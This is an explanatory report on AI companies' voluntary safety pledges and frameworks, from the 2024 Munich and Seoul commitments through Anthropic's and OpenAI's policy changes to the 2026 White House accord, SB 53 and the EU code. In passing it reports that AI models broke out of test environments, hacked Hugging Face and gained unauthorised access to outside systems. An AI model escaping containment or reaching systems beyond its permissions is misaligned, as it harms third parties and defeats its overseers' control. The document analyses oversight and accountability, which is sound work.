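In February 2024, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok signed an accord on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. They promised "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The signatories made eight pledges, including to detect deceptive content, educate voters and be open with the public about their policies.

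In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, checked what the accord's 27 signatories did next. They had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates in September, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 for information in December.

About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website. Twelve replied to the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to respond, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight pledges. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times.

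The answers varied in quality. Google told Warner that it had put €25 million into media literacy, a claim that someone could check. X replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe anything they had done.

The Brennan Center's ratings are generous, because it took every claim as true and gave each company its best rating from the three opportunities. But its lowest rating, "Commitment not met or no information provided", has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' zeros, because it never depended on evidence that a company had failed to act. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a company received this rating only when it did not report or its report left out that pledge. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of these ratings and omissions for the rest. However, openness with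 the public was one of the Munich pledges, so a company that reported nothing arguably broke at least that one.

The Brennan Center concedes that nobody has directly tied the result of a major election in 2024 to AI-made disinformation. This is little evidence either way on whether the Munich accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it. For future accords, the Brennan Center suggests that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits. That would remove the reliance on companies' own accounts, but judging by the chemical industry's experience, the benefit would depend on whether auditors checked results or only procedures. The Munich accord applied to the 2024 elections, and Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out soon afterwards that the accord's time frame had ended.

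### After the change of administration

The 2023 commitments have no end date, but the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order after taking office on 20 January 2025. The commitments were the companies' own promises, and Wang and colleagues note that the rescission did not undo them. Wang and colleagues' scores stop three weeks before the inauguration, so they can't show whether the companies' behaviour changed afterwards.

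Amazon explicitly stood by the White House commitments. When the Brennan Center asked companies about these and the Munich commitments, Amazon (2025) replied on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". It described its testing, partnerships and invisible watermarks, but not how it protects its model weights, the commitment with the lowest average score.

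Google sent a detailed update on each commitment. The company described the commitments as building on work it had started in 2014, which suggests that some of that work would have happened without them. But Google sent the update on 17 January, three days before Trump took office, so it is evidence only that the company still took the promises seriously at the end of Biden's term. The commitments did not require signatories to confirm their promises to the new administration or to announce that they were dropping them, so a company could abandon them quietly, as many others did with their climate targets.

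## The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

In 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers, but not that they would hold back a model that failed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised that too. Keeping this promise could set a developer back months while its rivals move ahead, so it is a much harder test of voluntary commitments than a promise to publish reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since come close to having to hold back a model.

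### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, in which each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one.

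Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. It may release such a model if it can reliably block those requests, because the remaining risk is then below the threshold. Otherwise it has to hold the model back. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where no safeguard would be enough.

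The commitments give companies a lot of leeway. They cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer some way behind the leaders can argue that the promise to stop doesn't apply to anything it makes. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no inspector checks compliance.

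### Who published a framework

The number of signatories had risen to 20 by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what they published. The table shows the position in late 2025.

| What the signatory had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
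| A related document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The total was still 12 in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework that June, and urged Mistral to publish one.

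The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and a visible result. It is also the promise that signing most plausibly affected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit didn't prompt those. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven later published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, had published none by June 2026. The comparison is crude because the companies willing to sign may have been the ones already planning a framework. California and the European Union have also since begun to require frameworks by law, which makes it harder to tell whether signing affected anything published or updated later.

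Even so, eight of the 20 signatories missed a promise that required little more than writing a document. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded soon after the Paris summit that companies had fallen short. In the group's press release, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), Jimmy Pham warned that companies could gain the reputational benefits of safety promises without following through. The chemical industry had the same problem when nobody checked whether companies kept its pledge.

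### What SaferAI found in the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria include whether a company specifies how much risk it will accept and whether its internal auditors have a role. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave a supporting quotation and suggested an improvement.

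Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores look very low partly because nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their procedures, and the researchers accept that low marks may be natural for a young field.

The companies' shortfall against each other's best practices is harder to excuse. Suppose one company scores 80% for its audits and nothing for its thresholds, another scores the reverse, and the two criteria count equally. Each company gets 40%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would get 80%. Stelling and colleagues did this calculation with the real frameworks and found that a company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They call this score the "peer ceiling".

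| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where AI companies can copy other industries without any scientific advance. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's. Analysing risk is harder, and even the best practices in that area scored only 39%.

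Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades depend on what companies publish and can't show what they do.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

To show that a company had broken its promise to stop, an outsider would need evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, that the safeguards had not brought the risk back down, and that the company had carried on. The company holds nearly all of this evidence.

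Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable test. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who makes the final decision.

An AI company could promise, "We will stop training if the model completes more than half the tasks in this hacking test, until an outside laboratory confirms that our safeguards work." An employee with the test results could prove a breach. If another company promised, "We may consider pausing if we judge the risk to be severe," nothing it did could break the promise, because it would keep its word even if it considered pausing and decided against it. The American government could show that MORSECORP's security score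 was false because the score was based on 110 specific requirements, whereas AI developers write their own requirements.

Sometimes a precise test doesn't exist. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

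A company also has a reason to resolve the ambiguity in its own favour. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, testers will be under pressure not to declare it. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its framework.

Google's dispute with its critics over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose from a similar gap in the wording. Google made the model available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until several weeks later. British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the March version as experimental, which in its view meant that the full documentation could follow. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" about how a company assesses risk but doesn't specify when. It is therefore hard to call a late report a clear breach, although it leaves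 outsiders unable to object before the public starts using the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Google, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as evidence that letting companies judge themselves against their own rules is already failing.

### Where Anthropic's policy changed its conduct

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

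PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that many people thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

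The best evidence that a framework changed a company's conduct comes from May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its framework. When it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

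This account is plausible. Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards 20 months earlier, before it knew which model would need them, and it had to make them work before launch. However, Anthropic is the only source for the account, and a company worried enough to write the policy might have built the classifiers without it. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or had similar models and reached the same solution.

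Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied it. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state, from stealing a model. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. The safeguards were still a real improvement, but not quite what Anthropic had promised.

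### Where Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic had adjusted its rules to fit its conduct before, on a small scale. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses, which are still listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. In response, it extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse tests. It had also failed to design one set of tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required, so it changed the policy to match. Anthropic judged, probably correctly, that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, but it had itself written the rules, found the breaches and decided what to do about them.

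A more important change this year concerned Anthropic's threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish an explanation of how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

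Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to publishing the same kind of case when a model reaches the new threshold.

The same revision, version 3.0, dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. The promises to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now depend on competitors and apply only to very capable models. The table summarises these promises, and its last row shows the situation that the other rows do not cover.

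| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
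| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and some have weak safeguards | No delay |

The last row covers a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company can't meet the strictest security standards alone. It cites a RAND report that says defending a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made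 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument has some force, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023. It had rivals then too, and the footnote shows that it had considered what they might do. Since then, governments have been slower to act than it hoped, and its own models have come much closer to the thresholds. The timing supports critics who think the company gave up the promise because it might soon have to keep it.

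According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, because a promise to pause makes it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They point out that an actual pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk too high while justifying the release won't have that effect.

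They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would make things worse. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the added risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely. They also stress that Anthropic hasn't weakened any existing safeguard.

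In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it will grade in public but does not treat as binding. By 2 April it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report. These are little evidence of how it will handle the hard goals. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report only if it covers a very capable model and leaves out important information. Otherwise Anthropic assesses its own reports, although it now commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures.

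Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

### The July 2026 review

In July WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had backed away from safety commitments. It was reporting on the AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI.

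Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and research up to 3 June 2026, and a questionnaire that five of the companies completed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

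The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came near certain danger levels. They called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. SaferAI had noticed the same drift in 2025 and added that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't record and justify its changes.

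The panel's grades need some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt. A more sympathetic panel might have given every company higher marks. But the finding about pauses depends much less on the panel's views, because anybody can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Anthropic's explanation confirms the finding in its case.

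OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has its own exception for rivals, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

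These conditions are stricter than they sound, but they still tie OpenAI's standard to that of the competitor with the weakest safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 60% and still have stronger safeguards than the rival, as long as it judged that attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model. If the rival has a similar clause, it can point to OpenAI's 60% as a reason not to improve.

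### OpenAI's pause

In the same framework, OpenAI set two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Critical cybersecurity model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

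The models got there first. The table gives the sequence of events in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training, then restores it with restrictions |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, is Critical in cybersecurity |
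| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, and its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" involved and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If the monitors raise a serious alarm, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

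It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July because of the hack, more than two weeks before it had evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also attributes the two-week pause to the hack. Staff pressure may have mattered as well. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

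The framework more plausibly influenced what happened after 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases that day's announcement on the framework's definition of Critical, and OpenAI then restricted work on Astra to its most secure systems. A company without a written threshold might have treated the same test results as good news about its product.

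But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development completely, and some training and testing continued where the new controls were in place. Whether this broke the promise depends on when Astra became Critical and when the safeguards became adequate, and OpenAI decided both. It formally rated the model as Critical only in the announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient, so Astra never officially met the condition for a halt. OpenAI may have been right about the safeguards, but outsiders cannot show whether it kept the promise.

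During the pause, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and it has since released Astra. The revision will be a good test of whether the episode strengthened the rule. If OpenAI replaces "halt further development" with something closer to what it did in August, it will have changed the rule to match its conduct, as Anthropic did.

Days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, though in its case staff had accidentally given them internet access. Anthropic had the highest marks from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, yet it carried on, while OpenAI paused even though the institute had just criticised it for weakening its promise to do so. This suggests that a strong framework on paper is a poor guide to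 which company will stop, although the two companies' problems weren't identical and one episode can't show that frameworks don't matter.

OpenAI also published rare data on the effects of a partial halt. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. The amount devoted to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

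Researchers had found other uses for the chips. That may be harmless if the other models are less dangerous, and some of the work may have been on safety. But the Seoul promise applies to one model at a time, so a company can keep it and still do almost as much AI research as before.

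## The 2026 White House accord and commitments backed by law

The Seoul commitments left each company to judge whether it had kept its promise. In September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had got into outside systems without permission, six developers signed further promises at the White House. These have no legal force either. But California and the European Union had by then begun to set penalties for breaking some safety promises, and older consumer laws can sometimes apply when a company misleads people about what it does.

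### What the six companies signed

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The title refers to AI in general rather than to a future machine that outthinks people, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

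Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats
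- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the open internet. The controls should raise an alarm, and the internal team should find out why the test environment leaked. The auditor should check whether such alarms go off reliably, and the board committee should keep following up until the leak is fixed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed similar incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

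The September text set no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A moral commitment can influence behaviour, since many people keep their word for its own sake, and the signatures of six named people make this accord somewhat more personal than the usual corporate pledge. But the accord is worded in general terms, and its promise isn't made to anyone in particular.

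The signatories also had a large part in writing it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg sent a draft round before the White House lunch and Huang gathered support for it, although administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

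Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the lunch. This is weak evidence that either company opposes voluntary commitments, since both signed the 2023 White House commitments and have published safety frameworks.

### The December deadlines

In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed dates for the accord's goals. Semafor, which first reported the dates, called the accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House then published the commitments on X. The December list includes SpaceX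 in place of xAI, which was in the September accord. Both are Musk's companies.

The first two columns of the table follow Stan's summary of the White House statement.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if somebody publishes it |
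| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it appears, and what is in it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to have met and reviewed compliance | Very little, and missing the meeting would not break an "aim" |

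The roadmap is the only item that is inherently public, so on 1 January anybody will be able to see which companies have announced one. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories failed a similar test. The six companies that have just given the president their word will probably do better, but a company can announce a plan for controls long before it has them in place.

The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, keep every promise in the table, and have no audit report a year later. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards they would presumably use. Because these standards are "internal", an auditor may end up confirming that a company follows rules it wrote for itself. The chemical industry's audits had a similar weakness.

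Still, the dates are an improvement on September. Before December nobody could have said that a signatory was late.

### The argument over the accord

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start "that the whole industry could come to". This is a reasonable defence of vague wording, because a stricter text might have had two signatures instead of six. Amodei, who has argued for slowing down frontier development, also called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more satisfied and, according to Basu, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

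Trump argued that outsiders can't do the job. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, in remarks quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He has a point about the difficulty, but the accord he had just signed relies on outside auditors doing this. Johnson gave a better reason for not legislating yet: the technology had moved so fast that an earlier House report on AI laws was "rendered obsolete". Promises can be revised much faster than statutes.

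Critics mostly object that nothing happens to a company that breaks the accord. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. That claim is too strong, because a well-worded oath with no penalty reduced lying in the tax game. But the stakes there were a few pence, and a frontier developer that delays a model may give up a great deal of money.

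Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) lists the tools she had in mind, including standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the checks find. The accord includes a version of the last, since each company promises that its board committee will see to repairs, but it has no provision for telling outsiders about failed checks.

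Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Olson (2026) points out in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many of the organisations able to evaluate frontier models employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models. Sceptics in the industry object to METR in particular, citing its personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Some of this is unavoidable, because the people who understand these systems learned about them by working on them. But the accord lets each company choose its own evaluator, and companies will have plenty of sympathetic ones to choose from.

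The internal team may be the weakest layer. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside staff warnings about security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI had people who could see the problem but lacked the power to make anyone act on it. The accord says that companies must "empower" the internal team but, like the 2023 commitments, does not define the word.

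Some signatories support stronger measures than those they signed. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" so they can verify whether a company follows its own commitments. A company that would accept audits if its rivals had to as well has good reason to prefer a law to an accord, because an accord doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it.

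### Promises that the law can enforce

The table compares the accord with two laws and with ordinary consumer protection.

| | Who writes the promise | Who can act on a breach | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 accord | The companies, with the White House | Nobody | None |
| California's SB 53 | Each company, on topics set by the state | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
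| EU AI Act and its code | Independent experts, for the EU | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Consumer law | The company, in its public statements | Federal and state authorities, and some customers | Varies widely |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write a safety framework, publish it, and comply with it. The last duty matters most here because it gives legal force to what had been a voluntary document.

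The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that one incident involving the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

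SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is complying with its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The law's strength is that it gives a state access to evidence. Outsiders can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt work on a Critical model, but a state that sued the company for breaking its framework could demand the internal test results and question the staff who rated the model.

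SB 53's main weakness is that it sets the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to. It does not say how much risk is too much or require anyone to promise a pause. If a framework says "we may consider pausing", it is no easier to show that the developer broke its word in California than anywhere else. The law may even encourage such vague wording, as liability can in other settings. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause this year, though it would have required an explanation, which Anthropic gave. A company could also loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change afterwards, within the 30 days.

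The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter companies of this size by itself. Suppose a developer has promised to finish an outside test before each release, and skipping the test would bring in an extra $20 million. Even if the state were certain to win the maximum for one violation, the developer would still be $19 million ahead. The gain could be smaller, because the attorney general might count several violations and a public lawsuit would hurt the developer in other ways.

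It is too early to know whether SB 53 has changed conduct, and the evidence will be hard to interpret because the leading American developers had frameworks before the law took effect. The number of Seoul signatories with a framework was the same in March 2026 as in late 2025. So the law seems, at least at first, to have mostly made existing promises enforceable. Congress has tried to override state AI laws, so far without success.

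### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025 and apply whether or not a company has signed anything.

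The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the AI Act's requirements. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to keep a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models by the time it goes on sale. Much of this information is not made public. California's law is more useful to researchers and journalists, while the European one gives more information to a regulator that has the staff to use it.

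Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act requires.

This list differs from the White House accord's. Meta refused the European code, and its chief executive then drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but stayed out of the accord. Companies seem to judge each text separately, rather than being for or against safety promises in general, and the accord Meta accepted was a single page with no penalties.

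Signing the code has regulatory advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information. So although signing is voluntary, the code has legal backing, which the chemical industry's programme never had.

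The Commission's power to fine companies over these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. For a developer with €30 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine of 3% would be €900 million. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The threat of fines remains untested, since four months is little time for a regulator to open a case and finish it.

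### When a public promise becomes evidence of deception

A company can also get into legal trouble over a promise that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Every state has a similar law.

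Suppose a developer's website says that an independent auditor reviews every model before release. A hospital chooses the developer's product partly for that reason, but the developer skipped the audit for the model the hospital bought. The statement was specific, false and important to the buyer, so it could support a deception case even though the developer was not required to promise an audit. "We take safety seriously" could not support one, because no reasonable customer would treat it as a statement of fact.

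A first deception case usually ends in an order about the company's future conduct, and the large fines come if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, told its users that they could keep information private, but the FTC accused it of repeatedly letting others see that information. The company settled in 2011 by accepting an order. In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty after deciding that Facebook had broken it.

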